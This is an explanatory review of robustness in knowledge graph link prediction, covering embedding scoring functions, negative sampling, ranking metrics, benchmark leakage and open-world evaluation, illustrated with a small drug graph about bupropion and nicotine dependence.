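# Robustness of knowledge graph link prediction under real-world conditions

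## What is link prediction on a knowledge graph, and what would make it robust?

A knowledge graph stores facts about things, called entities, and the relations between them. Each fact is a triple (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (aspirin, treats, headache). The triples form a network in which entities are the nodes and each triple is a labelled arrow from one node to another. Search engines, question-answering systems and drug researchers all use such networks. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) gives the size of Google's knowledge graph as 18 billion facts about 570 million entities.

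Even very large knowledge graphs are missing many facts. Freebase, a public graph of general knowledge, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it, although its schema made that field mandatory. Link prediction, or knowledge graph completion, tries to infer missing facts from those already in the graph. Given an incomplete triple such as (bupropion, treats, ?), a model scores every entity as a candidate for the missing one and returns a ranked list. The model is robust if that list can still be trusted when the graph is full of gaps, partly wrong or out of date.

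### A small graph with one link missing

Hetionet, a biomedical graph, contains a compact example with a known answer. Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, built Hetionet from 29 public resources to search for new uses of existing drugs. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, targets the gene CHRNA3 (strictly, the protein it encodes). So does the antidepressant bupropion. Variants of the gene go along with nicotine dependence, and both drugs can cause terminal insomnia, which means waking too early. With bupropion's older use added, this gives seven triples:

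- (varenicline, binds, CHRNA3)
- (bupropion, binds, CHRNA3)
- (CHRNA3, associated with, nicotine dependence)
- (varenicline, causes, terminal insomnia)
- (bupropion, causes, terminal insomnia)
- (varenicline, treats, nicotine dependence)
- (bupropion, treats, depression)

Bupropion was approved for smoking cessation in 1997, but the catalogue of treatments used to build Hetionet omitted that use. The triple (bupropion, treats, nicotine dependence) is therefore true but missing from the graph. The model that Himmelstein and colleagues trained on Hetionet ranked bupropion ninth among 1,538 drugs for nicotine dependence.

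A triple missing from a knowledge graph is false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption. For example, if a graph has no triple linking bupropion to smoking, the closed-world assumption implies that the drug does not help smokers. Only the open-world assumption fits real graphs, because their compilers often record just the main facts, such as a film's leading actors but not the rest of the cast. But training and testing both need examples of wrong answers, and few graphs record any. Researchers therefore use something close to the closed-world assumption for both, which causes considerable trouble.

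### Scoring a triple

An embedding model learns one vector per entity and one per relation. Its scoring function turns the three vectors of a triple into a number, which is higher for more plausible triples. Four scoring functions appear often. The last column below follows the analysis in *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) of four patterns: symmetric relations (married to), one-way relations (parent of), pairs of inverse relations (parent of, child of) and composition (my mother's husband is my father).

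| Model | Score of (h, r, t) | Patterns it cannot capture |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖h + r − t‖ | symmetric |
| DistMult | Σ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ | one-way, inverse, composition |
| ComplEx | real part of Σ hᵢ rᵢ conj(tᵢ), complex vectors | composition |
| RotatE | −‖h ∘ r − t‖, complex vectors, every rᵢ of length 1 | none of the four |

The symbol ∘ stands for multiplication element by element, and conj flips the sign of a complex number's imaginary part.

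TransE is the easiest to calculate by hand. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, by Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, introduced it in 2013. It treats a relation as a step in space, so adding the relation's vector to the head's vector should give a point near the tail. Suppose *treats* has the vector (2, −1) and the six entities have the vectors below. Bupropion is at (1, 2), so adding *treats* gives (3, 1). Nicotine dependence is at (3, 2), so the differences are 0 and −1, their absolute values sum to 1, and the score is −1.

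| Entity | Vector | TransE score as answer to (bupropion, treats, ?) |
|---|---|---|
| depression | (3, 1) | 0 |
| nicotine dependence | (3, 2) | −1 |
| bupropion | (1, 2) | −3 |
| varenicline | (1, 3) | −4 |
| CHRNA3 | (4, 4) | −4 |
| terminal insomnia | (0, 3) | −5 |

The example also shows a weakness of TransE. Bupropion treats two conditions, but a single step from bupropion can reach both only if they share a location. Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bringing Light Into the Dark* that TransE therefore pushes all the tails of a one-to-many relation towards the same vector.

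DistMult multiplies the head, relation and tail vectors element by element, instead of adding the relation to the head as TransE does, and sums the products. With the same vectors, the score is 1·2·3 + 2·(−1)·2 = 2. Swapping the head and tail doesn't change the product, so the nonsensical triple (nicotine dependence, treats, bupropion) also scores 2, whereas TransE scores it −5.

*Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) fixed the defect by using complex numbers. Suppose the vectors are (1, i) for bupropion, (i, 1) for *treats* and (i, i) for nicotine dependence. The paper's model, ComplEx, uses the complex conjugate of the last entity's vector, so the score is 1·i·(−i) + i·1·(−i) = 1 + 1 = 2. In the reverse direction, the first term becomes i·i·1 = −1 while the second stays at 1, so the score is 0. The imaginary part of a relation's vector makes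 the score depend on direction, while the real part contributes equally in both directions.

RotatE can use the same three vectors. Multiplying by i is a quarter turn and multiplying by 1 is no turn, so *treats* rotates bupropion from (1, i) to (i, i), which is the vector for nicotine dependence. The distance is 0, which gives the best possible score, while the reversed triple scores −2. RotatE can also represent composition, because two rotations in a row add their angles.

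None of these numbers is a probability. Ali and colleagues note that a score's meaning depends on the model, and a user cannot infer from a score of −1 alone how likely bupropion is to work.

### Training on made-up negatives

The vectors start out random, and training moves them until true triples outscore false ones. As the graph holds only true triples, the usual remedy is negative sampling: take a training triple, replace its head or its tail with a random entity, and treat the result as false. TransE's loss for one such pair is

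max(0, γ + d(true triple) − d(made-up triple)),

where d is the distance (the score without its minus sign) and γ is a margin. Once the made-up triple is farther off than the true one by at least γ, the loss is zero and nothing moves.

With γ = 2 and the vectors above, the training triple (varenicline, treats, nicotine dependence) has a distance of 0. Replacing the tail with terminal insomnia gives a distance of 4 and a loss of max(0, 2 + 0 − 4) = 0, so this negative doesn't affect the model. Replacing the head with bupropion gives a distance of 1 and a loss of 1, so training pushes bupropion away from nicotine dependence, even though bupropion does treat it and the graph is just missing that fact.

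In a graph with thousands of entities, a random replacement seldom produces a true fact, so many implementations do not check the negatives against the known triples. Two refinements change the risk from accidental truths, in opposite directions. Bernoulli sampling reduces it by more often replacing the side where an accidental truth is less likely. Hetionet has 755 *treats* triples connecting 387 drugs to 77 diseases, or about 2.0 diseases per drug and 9.8 drugs per disease, so the method would replace the drug 17% of the time and the disease 83%. Self-adversarial sampling, which Sun and colleagues introduced with RotatE, can increase the risk. It gives more weight to negatives that the current model scores highly, because obviously false ones teach it little. In the toy case, at a temperature setting of 1, the bupropion negative would get 95% of the weight and the insomnia negative 5%.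 This weighting is efficient if the high-scoring negatives are false, but if they are true facts missing from the graph, it trains the model most strongly to reject them.

### Models of other kinds

A graph neural network (GNN) computes an entity's vector from those of the entities linked to it. Bupropion's vector would draw on those of CHRNA3, terminal insomnia and depression, and further layers would add information from their neighbours. A GNN can often use a drug's links to build a vector for it even if the drug was absent during training, whereas a plain embedding model would have no vector for it. This makes GNNs a natural choice for the inductive setting, where the entities to be predicted are new.

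Rule learners search for patterns that can be read as logic instead of using vectors. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, give the example that a person born in a city has the nationality of the country the city is in. Such rules hold often but not always, so each needs a confidence, which is the share of cases matching its conditions in which the graph also contains the conclusion. In the small graph, the rule "if a drug binds a gene associated with a disease, it treats the disease" matches two drugs. The graph contains the conclusion only for varenicline, so the confidence is 1/2, although the rule was right for both drugs. *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) names AnyBURL among current rule-based systems. Himmelstein and colleagues use a similar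 method that counts paths of many types between a drug and a disease, gives less weight to paths through highly connected nodes, and feeds the counts to a logistic regression. A user can then inspect the paths behind a prediction, such as the 365 paths for bupropion.

Language-model methods also use text. *Learning Chain Of Thoughts Prompts for Predicting Entities, Relations, and even Literals* (2026) describes systems that fine-tune a pretrained model on triples written as sentences, systems that retrieve a shortlist of candidates and rerank it, and systems that prompt an unchanged model with a multiple-choice question. *LLMs+Graphs* (2026) describes others that generate the missing entity directly. All of these systems can use what the model learned in pretraining. This helps when the graph is sparse, but it makes test results harder to interpret, because a model pretrained on text about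 bupropion and smoking can give the right answer without the graph.

### The ranking test

To test a model, researchers hold back some triples, train on the rest, and check how high the model ranks the held-back triples. For the test triple (bupropion, treats, nicotine dependence), the tester hides the tail, has the model score all six entities in its place, and sorts them by score. In the TransE table, nicotine dependence comes second, behind depression, which is also a correct answer and appears as one in the training data. Filtered ranking removes all other answers known to be true before computing the rank, so nicotine dependence moves up to first. For each test triple, the tester also hides the head and ranks the candidates, in this case for (?, treats, nicotine dependence).

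When Bordes and colleagues introduced filtering, it raised the share of correct answers that TransE ranked in the top ten on their Freebase test set from 34.9% to 47.1%, with no change to the model. But filtering can only remove true answers that somebody has recorded. Had the graph lacked bupropion's use for depression, the model's correct prediction of it would have pushed the test answer down one place.

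Two metrics summarise the ranks. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank, and Hits@k is the share of test questions with the correct answer among the top k. For four questions with ranks 1, 2, 10 and 50:

MRR = (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.405

Hits@10 = 3 / 4 = 0.75

MRR depends mostly on the top of the list. If the worst rank worsened from 50 to 5,000, MRR would drop only to 0.400 and Hits@10 would not change. If the answer at rank 2 moved to rank 1, MRR would rise to 0.53. This weighting may suit someone who can test only one candidate more than a laboratory that can screen fifty.

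Small choices in how models are trained and evaluated can affect scores more than the choice of model. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, observe that if the correct answer gets the best rank among all tied entities, a model that gives every entity the same score looks perfect. Ali and colleagues found that one published model, SimplE, had results close to 0% under a realistic treatment of ties and much higher ones when the correct answer got the best rank. Training matters too. Yang and colleagues retrained TransE with a different optimiser and got a Hits@10 of 53.9% on the same Freebase data where its inventors had reported 47.1%. DistMult, which ignores the direction of a relation, reached 57.7%. Retraining TransE therefore gained 6.8 points, while switching from the retrained TransE to DistMult gained only 3.8.

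### Splits and test graphs

The choice of held-back triples determines what the test measures. A random split samples them from the whole graph, so a test drug will usually have other *treats* triples in training. A cold-start split withholds every *treats* triple for a test drug or disease. For nicotine dependence, it would also remove the varenicline triple, leaving the model to find treatments with none on record and only the gene to work from. This is harder, but closer to the task of someone looking for a disease's first treatment.

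Most published scores come from a few graphs. Rossi and colleagues describe the first four below. Himmelstein and colleagues created Hetionet, and Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) introduced PrimeKG in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*.

| Graph | Entities | Triples | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 14,951 | 592,213 | Well-covered Freebase entities, 1,345 relations, many of them near-copies or reversals of others |
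| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 310,116 | FB15k cut down to 237 relations to remove that redundancy |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 93,003 | Word senses from the dictionary WordNet, 11 relations, inverses removed |
| YAGO3-10 | 123,182 | 1,089,040 | Entities with at least ten different relations and their neighbours, largely attributes of people |
| Hetionet | 47,031 | 2,250,197 | Drugs, diseases, genes, side effects and more, 24 relations |
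| PrimeKG | 129,375 | 4,050,249 | 17,080 diseases and their biology, with indications, contraindications and off-label uses |

FB15k and YAGO3-10 were built from entities selected for having plenty of data, but a user studying a rare disease or a new company will have little. WN18RR's test set accidentally includes 212 entities that never occur in training, so about 6.7% of its test facts can't reasonably be predicted.

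### Two meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robustness" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Robustness to damage means that a model's performance drops little when someone deletes triples from its data, adds false ones or replaces true ones with false ones. The natural measure is the relative loss. If MRR falls from 0.405 to 0.324 after some share of the training triples is deleted, the model has lost 20%. The kind of damage matters as much as the amount. Deleting (bupropion, binds, CHRNA3) from the small graph stops the gene rule from reaching nicotine dependence, whereas deleting the link to depression does not affect the rule. *MissDiag* (2026), a framework for question answering over incomplete graphs, accordingly reports losses separately by type and severity of missing facts.

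A link prediction model is robust in use if its test score still holds on the questions it was built to answer. For example, Himmelstein and colleagues measured the chance that their model scored a true drug–disease pair above a false one (50% is guessing). The result was 97.4% for the 755 treatments that had also served as training examples, 85.5% for further treatments from DrugCentral, a separate drug database, and 70.0% for drug–disease pairs in clinical trials. The labels may explain part of that last drop, since many drugs in trials turn out not to work, but the 70.0% still could not have been predicted from the 97.4%.

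An evaluation metric can also fail to be robust in this second sense. Moon (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, argues that a metric should rank models in the same order even when only some of the true facts are available to check them against. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (2025) adds that an evaluation should show how much a model's score depends on popular entities, the few that appear in a great many triples while most appear in very few.

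A model can be robust to damage and still be useless in practice. For example, a model might answer every question about *treats* with the same list of diseases, ordered by how many drugs each already has. Deleting a tenth of the triples at random would barely change that order, so the model's relative loss in score would be tiny, but it would still be no help with a disease that has no treatment. Damage experiments also use the ordinary test score. If that score is a poor measure of usefulness on the intact graph, a small drop after damage is weak evidence that the model is still useful.

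## Does a high test score show that a model can find missing facts?

The ranking test hides facts that are already on record, whereas the real task is to find facts that nobody has recorded. Leakage raises test scores because some of the hidden facts also appear in the training data in another form, so a model can copy the answer. Unlisted true facts lower scores because the test penalizes a model for ranking a correct but unrecorded answer above the hidden one. These two errors need not cancel out. Leakage inflates results on relations that a graph records twice, while unlisted facts depress results on questions with many right answers, so the balance varies by graph and even by model.

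### Facts that the graph records twice

Suppose the small graph about bupropion had one more relation, *treated by*, and the training data included the triple (nicotine dependence, treated by, bupropion). A model could then predict (bupropion, treats, nicotine dependence) by learning that *treated by* is the reverse of *treats*, without learning any pharmacology.

ComplEx can represent this exactly if the vector for *treated by* is the complex conjugate of the vector for *treats*. If *treats* is (i, 1), then *treated by* is (−i, 1). The training triple then scores i·(−i)·1 + i·1·(−i) = 2, the same as the test triple in the earlier example. The two scores are equal for any pair of entities, so training that raises one also raises the other. TransE can do the same by reversing the sign of the relation's vector.

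Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, traced the many such reverse pairs in FB15k to Freebase, which stored each new fact in both directions. For example, it held one triple from the film *A Room with a View* to its director, James Ivory, and another from Ivory to the film. Using Freebase's list of reverse relations, they found that 41,529 of FB15k's 59,071 test triples, or 70%, had their reverse in the training set. In WN18, the predecessor of WN18RR, the share was 93%. Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen had already created FB15k-237 in 2015 to remove this problem, but many researchers went on reporting results on FB15k. Akrami and colleagues also found two other kinds of pattern that give away test answers.

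Duplicate relations have different names but nearly the same pairs of entities. FB15k has one relation for the position a footballer plays over a whole career and another for the position the footballer plays in a particular team. Most players never change position, so the second relation largely repeats the first. To detect such cases, let T₁ and T₂ be the sets of (head, tail) pairs of two relations. They count as duplicates if

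|T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁| > 0.8 and |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₂| > 0.8.

For the two football relations, the shares are 0.87 and 0.97. The same formulas find reverse duplicates if one first swaps head and tail in every pair of T₂.

The rule misses a small relation that lies inside a large one, because both shares must pass the threshold. Suppose a graph has 1,000 *binds* triples and 100 *inhibits* triples, and every drug that inhibits a gene's protein also has a *binds* triple for that gene. The shares are 0.1 and 1, so the rule flags nothing. Yet a model can infer a held-out *binds* triple with certainty whenever the matching *inhibits* triple is in training. In a less extreme case, the YAGO3-10 relations *is affiliated to* and *plays for* make up about 65% of the training triples. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.87, so a strict threshold of 0.8 would miss them too. RotatE's MRR is 0.612 on these two relations and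 0.304 on all the others.

A Cartesian product relation links almost every one of its heads to almost every one of its tails. For example, FB15k links travel destinations to the months for which Freebase has climate data, which means every month. The test for such a relation divides its number of triples by the number of possible pairs and again uses a threshold of 0.8. With 10 cities and 12 months there are 120 possible pairs, so if the graph contains 110 of them, the ratio is 0.92 and a model can safely guess the rest. Akrami and colleagues found 142 such relations among FB15k's 1,345. For one of them, which links computer games to the modes of play they offer, assuming that every pair is true gave an MRR of 0.80, against 0.42 for TransE. Predicting such facts is also rather pointless, since everyone already knows, for example, that Tokyo has a climate in January. Predicting the temperature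 would be useful, but FB15k doesn't include it.

To test how well copying alone could perform, Akrami and colleagues built a rule that finds pairs of relations with more than 80% overlap and copies answers from one to the other. The table compares the rule's Hits@1, in per cent, with that of four embedding models. ConvE runs a small convolutional network over the vectors, and TuckER factorises the whole array of possible triples.

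| Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rule | 71.6 | 1.1 | 96.4 | 34.8 |
| TransE | 26.9 | 19.1 | 31.1 | 5.1 |
| ConvE | 60.7 | 23.1 | 93.9 | 39.2 |
| RotatE | 73.8 | 23.9 | 94.4 | 42.5 |
| TuckER | 72.9 | 26.2 | 94.6 | 42.8 |

The rule beats every embedding model on WN18. On FB15k-237, where there is almost nothing left to copy, it drops to 1.1%, while RotatE loses two thirds of its score and its lead over TransE shrinks from 47 points to 5. The apparent progress on FB15k over the years therefore came mostly from better detection of reversed triples. WN18RR removes only some of these reversals. It still has three symmetric relations, such as the one that links *question* and *inquire* in both directions, and about a third of its test triples have their reverse in training.

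The drop in scores from FB15k to FB15k-237 somewhat overstates the effect of leakage. Toutanova and Chen also deleted every test triple whose two entities were directly linked by any relation in training. This removed harmless cases too, such as people who died in the city where they were born. A comparison within FB15k avoids this problem. ConvE had an MRR of 0.734 on the redundant part of the test set and 0.454 on the non-redundant part.

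Another of the paper's arguments is weaker than it looks. Of the test triples on which RotatE had a better reciprocal rank than TransE, 78% had a reverse or duplicate in the training set. But at least 70% of all test triples had one, so 78% is not far above what we would expect by chance. The figure for Hits@1 is 94%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Akrami and colleagues accept that some correlated relations arise naturally, and that predicting one from another is worthwhile if the people who compiled the graph collected only one of them. Such a prediction is a fair test only if the matching triple will also be there when someone uses the model. Freebase always added both directions of a relation together, so a user would never have needed to predict one from the other.

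Questions that remain after reversals are removed can still be easy. In *CoDEx*, Safavi and Koutra (2020) tested a baseline that ignores the entity in the question and ranks candidates by how often each appears with the relation in the training data, leaving out answers already given there. On FB15k-237, this baseline reached an MRR of 0.236, against 0.356 for the best embedding model, which did no better than the baseline on 15% of the test triples. One reason is that Toutanova and Chen did not screen for Cartesian products, so the months of the year are still in the test set. Another is that some relations have lopsided answers, such as *gender*, for which 78% of the answers are *male*. On CoDEx-M, a graph of similar size that Safavi and Koutra extracted from Wikidata, the baseline reached only 0.135, against 0.337 for the best model. Although the best scores on the two graphs are close,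 a model has to learn much more to reach the one on CoDEx-M.

### Leakage in biomedical graphs

All of these examples come from general knowledge and dictionaries. *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage on the performance of knowledge graph embedding models* (Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same problem in three biomedical graphs, and also covers node degree and rare diseases. The graphs are Hetionet, BioKG (over 2 million triples) and ShepherdKG (over 5 million triples), which extends PrimeKG with data on rare diseases. The researchers trained seven embedding models and three GNN models, held back 10% of the triples for testing, and compared a version of each graph with leakage to one without.

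In ShepherdKG, the leakage came from routine data preparation. The 0.8 thresholds flagged no pair of relations and no Cartesian product. However, the graph stored each drug–drug link in both directions under the same name, so Brière and colleagues first removed 1.3 million mirror-image triples. Most models require directed relations, so the team then had to convert three undirected ones (between drugs, between diseases and between proteins). The usual way is to add a reversed copy of each triple under a new relation name. After a random split, the copy of a test triple will often land in the training set. For the clean version, the team deleted from training the reversed copy of every held-out triple.

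| Embedding model | MRR on ShepherdKG with leakage | MRR without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| ANALOGY | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| HolE | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| TransE | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Without leakage, ComplEx's score dropped by about a third, and it fell from first place to fourth among the embedding models. RESCAL, which gives each relation a full matrix instead of a vector, took first place. The remaining two, DistMult and TransD, scored low with or without leakage. Scores fell most on links between diseases, where ComplEx and ANALOGY reached an MRR of up to 0.6 with leakage and less than 0.1 without. The clean graph also has fewer training triples, but only about 5,000 fewer for this relation, which could hardly explain such a large drop by itself.

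Leakage changed the overall MRR of the GNN models by at most 0.006, and the best of them, GCNmax, reached 0.46 without it. The overall figure hides larger shifts on the redundant relations. There, GCNmax scored 0.49 with leakage and 0.43 without, while GCNmean did worse with leakage (0.17) than without it (0.24). Brière and colleagues suspect that the extra triples dilute the information that GCNmean uses. GCNmean averages over an entity's neighbours, so each neighbour's share of the result falls from a tenth to a twentieth when their number grows from 10 to 20. GCNmax keeps the largest value in each position, which extra neighbours do not dilute.

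Overall MRR was the wrong measure for finding new uses of drugs. The relation between a drug and the diseases it treats had no redundant copy in ShepherdKG, and no model scored above 0.27 on it, with or without leakage elsewhere in the graph. On BioKG and Hetionet, leakage similarly raised overall scores, mostly for embedding models, but did not consistently improve predictions of treatments.

Merging databases causes leakage that overlap thresholds cannot detect. The Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph (DRKG) combines six databases, including Hetionet, into 5.9 million triples. The databases often use different identifiers for the same drug. If bupropion appears twice, as A and as B, then (A, binds, CHRNA3) in the training set reveals (B, binds, CHRNA3) in the test set. The overlap formulas compare pairs of identifiers, so they treat the two triples as unrelated.

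Madeddu, De Carlo and colleagues (2025), in *VITAGRAPH*, cleaned DRKG by mapping identifiers and relation names to common standards. They resolved 2,508 redundant drug identifiers and removed 842,262 duplicate triples. They also checked random splits of the original graph for leakage, counting a test triple as leaked if the training set contained the same triple, its reverse, the same link under another relation name, or the same link for another identifier of the same entity. Leakage affected 65.5% of the test triples for interactions between proteins and 18.7% for a task they call drug repurposing. That task consists of links between drugs and genes, so the 18.7% doesn't directly measure leakage for links between drugs and diseases. They found no leakage for side effects, because all of DRKG's side-effect triples come from a single database.

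Those shares measure how common the leakage was, not its effect on scores. On protein interactions, the MRR of the GNN model CompGCN fell from 0.245 on the original graph to 0.150 on the cleaned one, but the MRR of another GNN, R-GCN, rose from 0.157 to 0.280. The error margins were as wide as ±0.26, and Madeddu and colleagues had added new data as well as cleaning the old, so the comparison cannot show how much the leakage raised scores.

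### Facts that a language model has already read

A language model may have learned a test answer during pretraining, and careful splitting of the triples cannot prevent that. The evidence that this inflates scores is still indirect.

*DuetGraph* (2025) tests whether BERT, an early language model, has memorised the texts that describe entities. Two link prediction systems, SimKGC and MoCoKGC, are built on BERT, and both do unusually well on WN18RR and poorly on other graphs. For each text, the test takes the 10% or 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) that BERT rates least probable and averages their log-probabilities. If even these tokens have fairly high probabilities, BERT was probably trained on the text. By this measure, it appears to have memorised over 70% of WN18RR's entity texts.

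This concerns descriptions of entities and not the test triples, but the two overlap. A dictionary definition usually names the broader category that a thing belongs to, and one of WN18RR's relations records that category. However, SimKGC and MoCoKGC might do well on WN18RR even with unfamiliar descriptions, because WordNet is about the general meaning of words, which language models capture well.

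Changing the names is a more direct control. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) replaces the names of historical countries with invented ones, so that a language model has to rely on the graph it is given. The benchmark does not test link prediction, because its tasks involve looking up, counting and connecting facts that the graph already contains, but the same method would work for link prediction. A tester could run each question twice, once with the real name (such as bupropion) and once with an invented one (such as "Drug 417"), and see how far the score falls. The gap would show how much the score depends on pretraining, though it would not separate memorised answers from useful background knowledge.

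Whether recall should count against a model depends on the job. A model that can recall the literature is useful to a curator who wants to fill gaps in a database with published facts. But a score built on recall doesn't help a chemist who is looking for a drug use that nobody has described.

### True answers that nobody listed

The closed-world assumption causes the opposite error. Suppose a graph lists only two treatments for nicotine dependence, with varenicline in the training set and bupropion in the test set. A model asked for (?, treats, nicotine dependence) returns nicotine patches, cytisine, nortriptyline and then bupropion. All four help people stop smoking, but the graph doesn't list the first three, so filtering leaves bupropion at rank 4 and the model scores 1/4. If the graph had listed them, the model would have scored 1. A second model that ranks insulin first and bupropion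 second produces a worse list but scores 1/2, twice as high.

In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) trained a model called BetaE on FB15k-237 and asked it which sports the 1956 Summer Olympics included. The test set listed swimming and sailing. Both ranked fifth after filtering, for an MRR of 0.20. The four answers ranked above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were also in the Games. The researchers found two more correct answers, canoe sprint and cycling, among the model's first 30 predictions. Counting all eight sports as correct raises the MRR to 0.82.

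They then ask how such gaps affect MRR in general. In their simplified setting, a question has N true answers, and each is missing from the test set with probability β. A model recognises each true answer with probability ℓ, which represents its real strength. It ranks the answers it recognises at the top, in random order, with no false answers among them.

Consider a listed answer that the model has recognised. Filtering removes the other listed answers, but m unlisted ones that the model also recognised remain beside it. The listed answer is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1, and its average reciprocal rank is

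(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m + 1)) / (m + 1).

A stronger model recognises the listed answer more often, which multiplies its expected score by ℓ. But it also recognises more of the unlisted answers, so m + 1 grows roughly in proportion to ℓ as well, and m + 1 is in the denominator. These two effects cancel. Only the sum in the numerator is left to grow, and it grows like a logarithm. The result is

MRR ≈ [ln(ℓβ(N + 2)) + 0.577] / [β(N + 1)].

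For a question with 43 true answers, 35% of them unlisted, this gives an MRR of 0.17 for a model that recognises half of the answers, 0.19 for one that recognises 70%, and 0.22 for one that recognises them all. Doubling the share of answers recognised (ℓ) from 50% to 100% therefore adds less than 0.05. If every answer were listed, MRR would roughly equal ℓ, so the same models would score about 0.5, 0.7 and 1.

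Chance variation can easily hide such small differences. With the same figures, Yang and colleagues calculate that, for a 5% risk of ranking the models in the wrong order, a tester needs at least 1,140 questions to tell a strength of 0.70 from one of 0.75, and 28,500 to tell 0.70 from 0.71.

The formula holds only if a question has many true answers, a fair share of them are missing, and the model is reasonably strong. It doesn't apply to a question such as where someone was born, which has only one true answer. It also assumes that a fact's chance of being missing is unrelated to how hard it is to predict. In real graphs, obscure facts are probably both harder to predict and more likely to be missing. Yang and colleagues extend the formula to such cases and find that, of two equally strong models, the one worse at recognising the missing facts will usually have the higher MRR. Adding more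 test questions can't correct this. They also acknowledge that real models don't put their top answers in random order.

To check the theory, they needed a graph with nothing missing, so they generated an artificial family tree with 6,004 people and 192,532 facts, all of which follow from logical rules. They trained 18 models and tested each one against the full list of true answers, then again after removing some at random. As a model improved on the full list, its score on the reduced list rose more and more slowly, as the formula predicts. In some comparisons, with 75% of the facts left, the model that scored higher on the full list scored lower on the reduced one. This confirms that the effect can occur with real training methods. But a family tree is far more regular than Freebase, so we can't tell from this experiment how large the effect is there.

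They suggest reporting a second metric that depends less on the very top of the list. One option replaces 1/rank with 1/log₂(rank + 1), which would give bupropion at rank 4 a score of 0.43 instead of 0.25. If different models score best on the two metrics, unlisted answers are one possible reason.

Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025), in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, measured the penalty on real data. They took a random 10% of each of two large graphs derived from Freebase and trained TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE on these subsets. They then scored the same predictions twice, first filtering out only the true answers recorded in the subset, then all those recorded in the full graph. The second filter raised MRR by between 3.94% and 6.98% in relative terms (RotatE, for example, went from 0.69 to 0.73 on one of the graphs) but hardly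 changed Hits@1.

That is a modest penalty given that nine tenths of the known facts were unlisted. Yang and colleagues' formula would predict a much larger one on questions with dozens of answers. Perhaps most of the test questions had only a few answers, or perhaps models trained on a tenth of the data found too few of the unlisted answers to lower their scores much. The averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The measured gain is also a minimum, because the full graph is incomplete and removing more true answers from the ranking can never worsen a test answer's rank.

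On these figures, leakage usually distorts scores more than unlisted answers do. Removing it lowered ComplEx's MRR on ShepherdKG by a third, and on FB15k it accounted for most of the best models' scores. But the figures come from different graphs, and on a question like the one about the Olympics, a test can count most of a model's correct answers as wrong because the graph doesn't list them.

### Wrong answers that somebody has checked

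Filtering with a larger graph only reduces the number of unlisted true triples, so somebody has to check an unlisted triple to be sure it is false. Safavi and Koutra did this for CoDEx. They used five embedding models to predict tails for triples in the graph, and kept predictions that were in a model's top ten, were of the right type (a country where the answer should be a country, for example) and were not in the graph. They labelled these true or false by hand and used only the false ones as test negatives. These negatives include (Frédéric Chopin, occupation, conductor) and (Vatican City, member of, UNESCO).

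Two other annotators labelled a sample of 100 and agreed with Safavi and Koutra 89.5% of the time on average. In 81% of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had labelled the statement true and the annotator had labelled it false. Most of the errors would therefore have excluded a usable negative, and few would have put a true fact in the test set labelled as false.

A tester who has negatives that are known to be false can ask a model to classify triples as true or false instead of ranking them. The table shows percentage accuracy on CoDEx-M with one negative for each true triple, so guessing would give 50%. The false triples have a random tail in the first column and, in the second, a tail drawn in proportion to how often it occurs as a tail in the graph.

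| Model | Random tail | Common tail | Hand-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 98.6 | 93.2 | 79.7 |
| ComplEx | 98.4 | 93.0 | 82.4 |
| ConvE | 97.9 | 93.4 | 82.6 |
| RESCAL | 97.7 | 92.1 | 81.8 |
| TuckER | 97.7 | 92.0 | 82.3 |

Random negatives make the task look solved. With hand-checked negatives, the error rate is about ten times as high, and TransE drops from first place to last. So a model can be very good at rejecting nonsense but much less reliable at telling a true answer from a plausible false one, which a person reading its top ten predictions needs it to do.

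An experiment by Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues illustrates why the hand-checking matters. They also built negatives from entities of the right type, taking the highest-ranked one whose triple was absent from the whole dataset, but they did not verify that those triples were false. On one of the two Freebase graphs, accuracy was between 57% and 62% on these negatives and between 80% and 95% on negatives of the wrong type. The models may be close to guessing among entities of the same type. But true facts missing from the dataset should also turn up among the highest-ranked absent triples, so some of the apparent mistakes may be correct predictions.

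CoDEx's negatives also have limits. They replace only the tail of a triple, and they were chosen to be hard for the same five models that Safavi and Koutra then tested. The labelling may be the more useful idea. To find false triples, they had to sort the models' unlisted predictions into true and false, and the share that is true directly measures how well a model finds missing facts. This measure requires neither held-out triples nor a closed-world assumption. But the labelling takes a lot of work. CoDEx-M alone has more than 20,000 hand-checked negatives. Some predictions also can't be looked up the way Chopin's occupation can, and finding out whether an untested drug works may take a clinical trial.

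## What happens when the training graph has gaps and errors?

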